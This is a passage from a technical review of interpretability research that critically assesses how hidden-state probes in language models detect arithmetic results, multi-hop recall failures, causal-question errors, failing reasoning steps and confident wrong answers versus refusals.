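If the two products are 0.95 and −0.31, the angle is 108 degrees and the digit is 3. The circular probe predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy, which was about as good as the larger probes. Linear regression failed at every layer. The digits form a rough circle in the later layers, so no single line puts them in order.

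The same three successful designs also recovered the hundreds digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. Half the answers were wrong, so a probe that read only the digit in the model's answer would have scored about 50%. At 90% accuracy, the probes must have recovered the correct digit for at least 80% of the wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes for the sum were doing the addition themselves. They trained neural-network probes on the two input numbers at layer 5, and these recovered each digit with an accuracy of 88% to 100%. If the probes for the sum could add, they should already have scored about 80% at that layer, an estimate from multiplying the accuracies for the hundreds and tens digits. But the sum became readable only in much later layers, so the probes for the sum were probably not adding from scratch.

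The probe may still have calculated part of the result itself. For example, later layers might hold the carry separately from the sum of the hundreds digits, leaving the probe to combine them. Sun and colleagues favour a similar interpretation, in which the probe refines partial, noisy information about the result. A further check would be to probe the same layers for a value the model has no reason to calculate, such as the hundreds digit of twice the first number plus the second. If the probe recovered that value equally well, its success on the real sum would be weaker evidence that the model had calculated it.

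The paper doesn't probe for the carry, the most obvious intermediate value. In one of its word problems, the model answered 2745 instead of 2645, possibly because it carried a 1 when it shouldn't have. A probe could show whether the carry was already wrong when the model chose the hundreds digit.

Sun and colleagues trained one probe to predict the model's output digit and another to predict the correct digit, then flagged an error when the two disagreed. They also trained detectors to predict directly whether the answer was right. Most were more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own probabilities would be a stricter baseline, because the model may often give a wrong digit only slightly more probability than the right one.

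The detectors' flags would be less reliable in ordinary use, where errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct sums. In 10,000 sums with 104 errors, it would catch about 99 of the errors but also flag about 495 correct sums, so only one flagged sum in six would be wrong.

The detectors also worked on word problems. Sun and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on plain sums were up to about 85% accurate on these steps, almost as good as detectors trained on the steps themselves. When the model wrote its reasoning freely, the best accuracy fell to 72%. For plain sums and steps written as equations, results on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 were similar to those on Gemma.

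Finally, the researchers tried to correct the errors. One detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those 200 were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. The best messages corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and changed none of the 22 correct steps. A more forceful message corrected fewer errors and spoiled one correct step. Error detection therefore has a practical benefit, but these corrections don't show that the readable sum affects the answer, because the researchers changed the text and not the hidden state.

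### Looking up two facts in turn

"Hopping Too Late," by Biran and colleagues, gives the best-known account of errors in two-step questions. Early layers find the intermediate name at the position where the first part of the question ends, such as the song title. Middle layers pass information about that name to the last token, where later layers look up the second fact. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact.

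They collected 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For instance, they dropped the *Imagine* question if a model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of *Imagine* is". To study errors, they kept only questions where the model answered each step correctly on its own. They then used Patchscopes to look for the intermediate name at the end of the first part and for the final answer at the last token. The table gives the results for correctly and incorrectly answered questions, in that order. Its last column shows the wrong answers they could fix with a method called back-patching.

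| Model | Intermediate name found | First layer, on average | Final answer found | Fixed by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 73% / 47% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 71% / 33% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 74% / 40% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 86% / 50% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 80% / 65% | 56% |
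| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 77% / 52% | 62% |

The layer averages only weakly support the idea that wrong answers come from a late first step. In LLaMA 3 8B the name appeared three layers later in wrong runs, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier. Patchscopes missed the name in 25% to 54% of the questions that models answered correctly, so if it misses the name for a single wrong answer, that doesn't show that the first step failed.

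Back-patching tests the account more directly. The researchers save the hidden state from a later layer and put it back at the same token in an earlier layer of the same run:

$$h'_{\ell_{\text{early}}} = h_{\ell_{\text{late}}}$$

The model then processes the state through some of its layers a second time. This should help if the model failed because it ran out of suitable layers. Across the six models, at least one back-patch at the last token produced the right answer for 36% to 62% of the questions originally answered wrong. For back-patches at the end of the first part, the range was 32% to 66%.

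These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. The pairs aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the experiment needs a control with equally many random edits. Similarly, all correct answers survived only in the sense that at least one pair left each answer unchanged. They don't present back-patching as a practical method, since they had no way to choose the layers in advance.

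Patchscopes may have done some of the lookup here too. It could easily generate the intermediate name from a state that represents the song, whatever the question is. A researcher could check this by applying it to "the release year of *Imagine*", which doesn't require Lennon. If his name appeared just as often, finding it in the two-step question wouldn't show that the model had completed the first step. The same concern applies to the final answer, which Patchscopes found in 33% to 65% of wrong runs, because putting a late state into an early layer of another prompt gives the model extra layers, much as back-patching does.

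*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues instead that the model recalls several related names with different strengths and then extracts an answer from among them. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens recall of names needed for the later step, even if the first step wasn't late. The paper also argues that strict layer-by-layer accounts don't easily explain why written reasoning helps so much. It proposes that each name the model writes down gives later tokens more context for recall.

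*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) considers whether the intermediate name has the right form for the second lookup. It studies facts that researchers add to a model, which the model often fails to combine in two-step questions (the "two-hop curse"). In Qwen2.5, matching the name's representation to the one used in the second step worked better at the layer where that step finishes reading the name (0.62–0.71 on the paper's accuracy measure) than at the layer where it starts (0.57–0.59). So a name can be available in time and still be of little use for the second lookup. A third possible cause is interference between the hidden states for the two steps, which Lu and colleagues used to predict such failures.

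### Yes-or-no questions about cause and effect

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for right answers that a model's hidden states contain but its output doesn't. They used CLadder, a dataset of short stories with questions about cause and effect, and focused on 80 questions where the story contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They paired each question about whether one thing causes another with a question that swaps the two. A linear probe trained only on stories that agree with common sense predicted the direction of cause and effect from the hidden state at the last token.

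Ding and Zhang's probe was at least 96.9% accurate in all the models they tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The logit lens did little better than chance, at 50% to 58%. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal direction but fail to express it in their answers.

The gap between the probe's score and the models' scores is probably much less meaningful than it looks, partly because they don't seem to cover the same questions. The models' scores all fit a total of 80 questions. The probe's score of 0.994 on Qwen2.5-7B does not, because 79 correct answers out of 80 would give 0.988 and 80 would give 1. It matches 159 out of 160, and 160 is the total if both questions in each pair count.

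Counting both questions would make the task easy for a probe that had learned nothing about the story. If the label depends on which of the two things the question names first, the probe only has to read their order. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the commonsense questions was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4 of 28, which is early for a causal inference, though not for reading word order. The 50% accuracy at layer 0 doesn't rule out this explanation if all the prompts end in the same token.

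The control task also can't show how much of the real probe's score came from word order. It gave each cause-and-effect topic a random label and used the same label for both questions in a pair, so a probe could do well by recognising the topic but not by reading the word order.

Ding and Zhang rely more on six sets of questions that separate a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right on all of these questions, so they show no gap between the two. When they trained the probe without two closely matched sets, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every question correctly.

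They also tested whether the hidden states affected the answer, using the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. For each pair of questions, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed. Removing the main direction along which the paired states differ reduced this gap by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The 96% reduction is nearly guaranteed, though, because removing the main difference between two states makes them nearly the same, whatever that difference represents. Using LEACE to remove the label reduced the gap by only 22%, so much of the effect may have had little to do with the label.

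Setting a state's component along this direction to a value typical of commonsense questions barely affected accuracy, and a larger shift also had little effect. Replacing the whole state worked better. For 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced the last-token state with one from a matched commonsense question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when the state came from a random question.

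They interpret the 24 corrections as evidence that the full hidden state can cause the right answer. But a patch after the last layer just copies the other question's "yes" or "no", which happened to be right 24 times out of 42. It would be more informative to edit an earlier layer and deliberately match or vary the other question's answer.

The best evidence that the models have the right information comes from their answers to a different question. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A", it was right every time, compared with 17.5% of the time when it answered yes or no in the same test. The correct option always came first, but a preference for the first option is unlikely to explain the result. Accuracy stayed below 40% when the options were "yes, it does" and "no, it doesn't", again with the correct one first.

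Choosing a direction may still be easier than answering the original question. If smoking prevented lung cancer, the influence would still run from smoking to cancer, but "No" would be a natural answer to whether smoking causes the disease. A model could therefore choose the right direction and still say "No" for a reason other than failing to express what it has encoded. To settle this, researchers would need yes-or-no questions with unambiguous answers, with "yes" correct for half the questions in each word order.

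### Hidden states from written reasoning

Researchers can also get intermediate values from a model's written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, from November 2026, tested whether hidden states from this reasoning could help the same model answer without writing out the reasoning. The study covered 25 tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

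The researchers inserted each hidden state from the written reasoning, one at a time, at the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer. They called a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

The probes outperformed controls that used only position in the reasoning, so position doesn't explain these scores. Differences between questions might explain them, because the test pooled states from many questions. Comparing states from the same question would show whether the probes identify useful moments in the reasoning or just easy questions.

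The researchers next averaged each question's recovering states to get $c^+$ and its failed states to get $c^-$, then combined them:

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

The two averages are only about 20 to 30 degrees apart, and subtracting half of $c^-$ moves the direction $d$ away from the failed states while keeping it close to the recovering ones. The last prompt token's state was then turned to point along $d$, without changing its length, before the model answered. The table compares this with other changes to the same state.

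| Hidden state before answering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Turned towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Turned towards the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Turned towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |
| Full written reasoning, for comparison | 69% | 77% |

Supplying a question's own direction corrected most direct answers, including 64% to 70% of those that the model got wrong both with and without written reasoning. But the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which states were recovering, so the direction may simply encode that answer. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model only had to choose from a few options, such as true and false. A direction built from states that make the model output "True" should have the same effect, even if those states contain nothing about why that answer is correct.

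The results for failed states fit this explanation. On true-or-false logic questions, turning Llama's state towards the average failed state reduced accuracy from 58% to 7%. If that state carried no information about the answer and the model still chose between true and false, the model should have been right about half the time. The 7% accuracy suggests the failed states usually carried the wrong answer. The change also came at layer 29 of 32, which leaves the model little computation before its first output token.

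Arithmetic is different, because a single direction is less likely to encode a complete numerical answer. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, but it wrote 39 tokens per question on average, often including short calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71", despite an instruction not to show its steps. The change therefore seems to have restored some written reasoning, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the hidden state already contained the final answer. Even the average direction for the task raised GSM8K accuracy to 32%, perhaps by making the model more likely to show its work.

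These directions can't yet correct new answers. Averaging them over a task gave no overall improvement, and neither did training a model to predict them from the question. Researchers could test whether the directions contain more than the answer itself by building them in the same way with a wrong option as the target. If a direction for "False" produced its target answer on true statements as often as a direction for "True" did, the original improvement would reflect only the answer the researchers had selected.

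## Errors in long reasoning: predicting failure and locating the step

Models trained to reason at length can write thousands of tokens before they answer. When such a solution is wrong, a researcher can ask whether the hidden states predicted the failure and which step caused it. Predicting failure needs only one label per solution, taken from the final answer. Finding the step is harder because it depends on what the model would have written if it had continued differently. A probe that predicts failure well may therefore not help find the step.

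### Estimating the chance of recovery

To estimate whether a solution could still have succeeded after a given step, researchers cut it off there and have the model write several new continuations. If 3 of 8 reach the right answer, the estimated chance of recovery is 3/8. A low rate at one step doesn't prove that the solution was lost, because a later step may have rescued it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues therefore use the highest rate $\hat p$ found at that step or any later one:

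$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} \hat p_{t'}$$

They count a solution as lost at the first step where $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. For three invented solutions with wrong final answers, the table shows how many of 8 continuations from each point were right.

| Solution | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never solvable |
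| B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Ruined at step 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Recoverable throughout |

In solution B, all the continuations from step 2 failed, but three from step 3 succeeded, so step 2 can't have made a correct answer impossible. The researchers call the three types capability gaps, PITs and near misses.

The type affects what to do next. A fresh attempt might solve B or C, while more attempts at A would probably be wasted. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range among 1,423 problems that small models had failed. Retrying was enough for 43%, and none of the methods tested worked for 20%. For the other 37%, retrying usually failed, but some change to the output probabilities did better.

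Subhnil and colleagues labelled every wrong solution that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gave to about 36,000 hard mathematics problems as never solvable, ruined at one step, or recoverable throughout. The shares were about 56%, 39% and 5% for the 4B model, and 53%, 38% and 9% for the 8B model.

"Never solvable" is too strong a description, because eight independent continuations will all fail 17% of the time even if the true chance of success is 20%. The researchers labelled some solutions twice, with different numbers of continuations. Of the 815 solutions classed as ruined at one step in one round, 84 were in a different group in the other, mostly "never solvable".

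They also stopped each continuation after 4,096 tokens, although the original attempts could run to about 16,000. Bulut found that, on problems Ministral-3 3B didn't solve almost immediately, the share it solved from scratch rose from 0% with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. For Gemma-4 E4B, the share stayed at 10–12%. A 4,096-token limit could therefore make a model like Ministral-3 fail every continuation of a problem it can solve.

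The step that "ruined" a solution may also have lowered its chance of success only slightly. If the number of successes out of 8 falls from 6 to 4, 2, 1 and then 0, the rule picks the last step, although most of the drop came earlier. This seems to be common, because Subhnil and colleagues report that the chance of recovery just before the ruining step was usually low. Only some solutions kept a chance above 25% until that point.

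### The first mistake is often not the step that ruins the solution

Another way to locate a failure is to look for the first wrong step. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro judge each step of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, with some human checking. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the solution. In Subhnil and colleagues' data, the median ruining step came later, 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

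The models and problems differ, but there is also good reason to expect a gap, because a model can make a mistake and then correct it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested this by inserting a wrong answer into a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning at 90 points where the model had already reached the right one. The model finished with the right answer in 93.6% of continuations, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

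A solution can also be likely to fail before it contains a visible mistake. Zhu and colleagues resampled from the last valid step before each failure. For just over a fifth of the failed solutions, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. For the rest, every sampled continuation failed even though the text so far was valid, so the first visible mistake may not have decided the outcome.

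A method that finds the first mistake may therefore not find the step where recovery becomes unlikely. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) presents one method for finding the first mistake, which looks for unusual movements between the hidden states of successive steps. It beat probes and measures of uncertainty on the data it was trained for, but the version that works without labels did not transfer reliably to other models and datasets.

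### Which failures a correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues' main probe, a transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters, is larger than most. It reads hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at each step and predicts whether the final answer will be right. On new problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier given eleven features of the written text, such as how often the solution backtracks, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

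They then checked which wrong solutions the probe missed, meaning those to which it gave at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed at 4B | Missed at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never solvable | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are compatible with an AUROC of 0.81. Only 17% of the 8B model's solutions were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of an error above one half. A lower cutoff would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

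With the 8B model, the probe missed ruined solutions about 35 percentage points more often than recoverable ones. Controlling for length, difficulty, answer position and the chance of success at the start reduced this difference to about 12 points. With the 4B model, the difference after these controls was under 4 points.

One possible explanation is that the probe partly detects whether the model has settled on an answer. New continuations of a recoverable solution still reach the right answer some of the time, even near the end, while those of a ruined one almost always fail, perhaps because the model has committed to its mistake. This would match the results on short factual questions, where probes detected varying errors much better than constant ones. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure which of the two types the text classifier misses, so the same pattern might be visible in the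 text.

A second probe on the same layers reversed the order. For wrong solutions, the researchers trained it on the recovery rates instead of the final label. At 8B, the first probe scored a ruined solution better than a recoverable one 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The labels may not be the whole cause, because the probes also differed in other ways, including how they weighted the steps. But the labels alone would push the second probe in this direction, since a recoverable solution has a higher recovery rate at the end by definition. The ordering therefore depends on the probe as well as the hidden states, and a probe's score can't be used to infer the type of failure without knowing how the probe was trained.

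The researchers also trained a classifier to separate problems labelled "never solvable" from those labelled "ruined at one step". With hidden states as input, it scored 0.65 at 8B, below the 0.67 of the best baseline that didn't use them. It scored 0.72 with activations from transcoders, which are sparse approximations of the model's feed-forward blocks. The information was therefore partly available inside the model, but the classifier trained on hidden states didn't extract it.

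### Length predicts the ruining step as well as the probes

Ruining steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps $L$:

$$t = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

The fraction $f$ was fitted on other problems. If $f$ is 0.75, the rule picks step 9 in every 13-step solution. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled step. Each step contains at least 400 tokens, so this five-step window spans at least 2,000 tokens.

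At 4B, a probe trained to read a whole solution and pick the step that ruined it was right for 46.3% of 2,289 solutions, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. It did not beat the rule in any of 10 training runs. At 8B, the only probe tested was one that predicts recovery rates, and it scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

There are signs that the hidden states contain information the length rule misses. The average of five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), though a second set of five gave a smaller gain that could be chance. In each run, the probe and the rule also judged partly different solutions correctly, and for about a third of the solutions exactly one of the two was right.

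A mistake in handling the token positions made the probes read each step up to 512 tokens too early, which could have hidden a better result. For about half the solutions, the state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. They think noise in the labels was the bigger problem, which is plausible given how often the two rounds of labelling disagreed.

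Searching with continuations is more accurate but takes a lot of computation. A search that tested about 6.6 points per solution found the labelled step, within the same window, 80.4% of the time. It needed at least four continuations at each point, or 26 or more extra partial solutions for each solution searched. The 80.4% is not comparable with the probes' scores because the search used the same continuations that had produced the labels.

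### Predicting failure from the first step

Yuan and colleagues make a bolder claim about early prediction. Their best result on new problems was an AUROC of about 0.95, for finished solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. For the four other models they tested this way, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement among five answers gave 0.82, and the model's stated confidence gave 0.67.

The probe reached 0.787 when it read only the hidden state at the end of the first reasoning step, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on word counts in that step. Yuan and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that the model conceals its awareness of errors that haven't yet appeared in the text.

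The gap doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the hidden state can contain information about the question, while the word-count classifier was given only the first step of the solution. A probe that detected hard questions would therefore produce the same gap. Word counts are also a weak basis for classifying text. On Kirin's logic puzzles, a word-count classifier given the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored 0.64, while a language model fine-tuned on the same text scored 0.77. Results from such models vary, however, and a second fine-tuned model scored only 0.55.

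The 0.787 comes from 89 solutions and has a wide 95% interval, from 0.634 to 0.840. On those same solutions, the probe scored 0.800 at the end of the full solution, far below the headline 0.95. The claim that the first step gives 98% of full performance is relative to the 0.800.

Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, 18 of 50 problems had both kinds among five attempts, and wrong solutions scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The probe therefore seems to detect something about the individual solution, but much less than the AUROC of 0.95 suggests. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong solutions scored lower, but the difference was not significant. Confidence scores also perform worse when the solutions are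 to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), the gap between the top two logits had an AUROC of 0.801 for solutions to different questions and 0.583 for solutions to the same one.

### Four attempts at repair

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to improve the answers in four ways. The table gives accuracy without and with each method.

| Method | Compared with | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
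|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction, best setting | No change | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Use the probe to choose among 12 solutions | Random choice | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Have the model revise every answer | First answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Insert hidden states from a correct solution | No change | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But choosing among finished solutions and asking for revisions don't change any hidden states, so these two methods can't test whether the signal affects the answer.

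The probe did badly at choosing among solutions to the same problem, which tests how well it diagnoses errors when the problem is held constant. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the 3-billion-parameter model's 12 solutions was right. Taking the most common answer gave 75% accuracy, while using the probe to choose gave 62%. A probe that mostly detects difficulty would give all 12 solutions similar scores and choose almost at random. The result therefore supports the other half of the conclusion but equally weakens the "diagnostic" half.

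The revision experiment mainly shows that the models were bad at revising, so no error detector could have helped much with this method. Yuan and colleagues also asked for revisions only when the answer was actually wrong, as a perfect probe would allow. The 3-billion-parameter model corrected only about one wrong answer in 40, which raised its accuracy by 1 percentage point.

One reason may be that many wrong solutions contain little worth keeping. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 32.9% of a model's failures contained a false equation that the researchers could locate, and about half of those had it in the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning followed by a clear error. Telling the model what was wrong corrected 18.5% of the training failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry.

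Only subtraction and patching test causation, and both had problems. The subtraction used

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. This multiplies the state's component along $\hat w$ by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary direction removal, but larger values reverse the component's sign. At $\alpha = 8$, a component of 1 becomes −7 and a component of −1 becomes 7. The edit could therefore push some states towards "right" and others towards "wrong", which makes the results at high settings hard to interpret. The direction also came from a probe's weights, which tend to steer poorly.

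Patching has a different difficulty in long solutions. Two solutions to the same problem use different words, so the fortieth token of one has no natural counterpart in the other. Copying that token's hidden state into the other solution transfers the wrong context along with any information about correctness, so the model is likely to produce incoherent text whether or not the error signal is causal.

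The most encouraging result in these tests is fragile. After subtraction, accuracy rose from 33% to 47% on problems that Qwen2.5-7B only sometimes solved. This may be a change from 5 correct answers to 7, because all the 7B accuracies in that experiment are consistent with a total of 15 cases.

A probe that mostly detects how hard a problem is would explain most of these findings. It would predict errors well across problems and early in a solution, but it would be poor at choosing between solutions to the same problem. Changing the hidden states along the probe's direction would be unlikely to help, because knowing that a problem is hard doesn't provide the solution. If the probe does mostly detect difficulty, "not causal" may be correct for it, but we would still know little about whether the hidden states contain another signal that affects the reasoning.

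### Using a probe to stop, choose or abstain

A probe can be useful without affecting the model's reasoning. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" and start checking it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the last-layer hidden states at these intermediate answers to predict whether each answer was correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics datasets and 0.67 on logic questions. The probes' scores were also fairly well calibrated on the datasets used for training. Probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics datasets, but those trained on mathematics reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.63 on logic.

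They then stopped the model as soon as the probe estimated at least an 85% chance that an answer was right. On the MATH dataset, this cut the number of tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have information about correctness that they don't use efficiently. The stopping rule shows that the probe's scores are useful, but not that the probe can tell a right intermediate answer from a wrong one on the same problem. A measure of difficulty could also beat a fixed rule by stopping early on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right, and letting the model continue on hard ones. The study has no question-based baseline, and Bulut predicts that adding one, along with a comparison within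 problems, would shrink the reported effect substantially.

Stopping early also does little to prevent errors, and its main benefit is saving tokens. When the model in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* had already reached the right answer, letting it continue lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points tested, all four continuations kept the right answer.

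Kirin's study of a looped model controls better for difficulty. In the first test, on logic puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 before the model had stated any answer, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens written so far. For a second set of harder puzzles, Kirin added facts about the question to the baseline, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, but that improvement could be due to chance.

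Difficulty can't explain the probe's 74% success rate on pairs of answers to the same puzzle. A later check found that in most pairs the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others, which is close to guessing. It may be detecting that the model is about to answer too quickly. That would still be a feature of the individual attempt and a possible cause of the error, but nobody would have found it from the overall AUROC alone.

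Kirin's probes were more useful than Yuan and colleagues' for choosing among finished answers. On 32 puzzles where the four sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, a probe picked a right answer 27 times, compared with about 21 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as length picked correctly 24 times, so the advantage of hidden states remains uncertain. A probe also helped decide which answers to reject. Of the 70% of answers it rated highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% for a selector based on length and token probabilities. That probe read almost the whole solution, often including the conclusion.

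Steering also failed in Kirin's study, but its directions came from older probes rather than the one that separated right and wrong answers to the same puzzle before the model stated an answer. So neither Kirin nor Yuan and colleagues have tested the most promising candidate for a causal signal. A fair test would take a direction from differences between attempts at the same problem, apply it before the model commits to an answer, and check whether it also changes how soon the model answers.

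## A full diagnosis: confident wrong answers in three small models

When asked who was the 27th president of the United States, Qwen3-1.7B answered Theodore Roosevelt. The correct answer is William Howard Taft. The model assigned the tokens in its answer an average probability of about 95%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught this error. It refused to answer some other questions, usually with a sentence beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff".

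Kazei asked whether the hidden state just before the first generated token shows if the model will give a confident wrong answer or refuse, and whether changing that state can turn such an answer into a refusal. Kazei labelled one set of errors, probed the corresponding hidden states, studied their geometry and intervened on them, then repeated much of the work on two other small models.

### Why the questions include obscure older facts

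A model's training data ends at some date, called the cutoff. If a test contained only famous older facts and events after the cutoff, the model would get nearly all its right answers on questions about the older facts. A probe could then predict correctness from the date alone.

Kazei therefore built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, with a third group of obscure older facts. These were probably in the training data, but the model was likely to get them wrong. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). Qwen3-1.7B's answers were:

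| Questions | Number | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

These counts explain part of the behaviour without any hidden states. The model gave 156 wrong answers to older questions and never refused one, so it seems to refuse because a question refers to something recent, not because it lacks the fact. But a recent date doesn't always lead to a refusal, since the model also gave 246 wrong answers to questions about events after the cutoff.

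The study treats all 402 wrong answers as confabulations. It doesn't test whether the model lacked the relevant facts, so some of the errors could come from false associations or from failures to recall facts the model had learned.

### Reading the state before the first token

Kazei saved every layer's hidden state at the last prompt token of each question, reduced it to 16 principal components and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were four classifiers that used only information about the question. One used word counts, and the one given the most information also used the subject area and the question's group in the table above. The results below are accuracies for the best layer and the best baseline.

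| What the probe predicts | Majority class | Best baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not, obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

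The correctness margins are no larger than the variation between cross-validation folds, while the refusal margins are about four times that variation. Kazei points out that this difference makes sense because the model itself produces the refusal, so its last hidden state has to encode the refusal, whereas correctness depends on facts outside the model.

The same argument supports a stricter baseline, the model's own first word. In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers, all the refusals and 10% of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal word such as "As" or "There". At those rates, sorting the 393 refusals and wrong answers after the cutoff by their first word would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 87% for the probe. The 94% is a rough estimate because the samples are small, but the probe probably reveals little that the first word wouldn't. The probe can detect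 the coming refusal somewhat earlier in the network, since its accuracy from layer 20 onwards was close to its peak at layer 28.

### How the labels favour the refusal probe

Qwen3-1.7B also graded its own answers as right, wrong or refusals, and some of its labels are hard to defend. It labeled the answer "As of February 2025, there is no United States Attorney General" a refusal, although it is a false claim. It labeled the answer that Ridley Scott had made no sequel to *Gladiator* wrong. If the labels depended partly on an answer's opening words, a probe that detects those words would agree with the labels too often.

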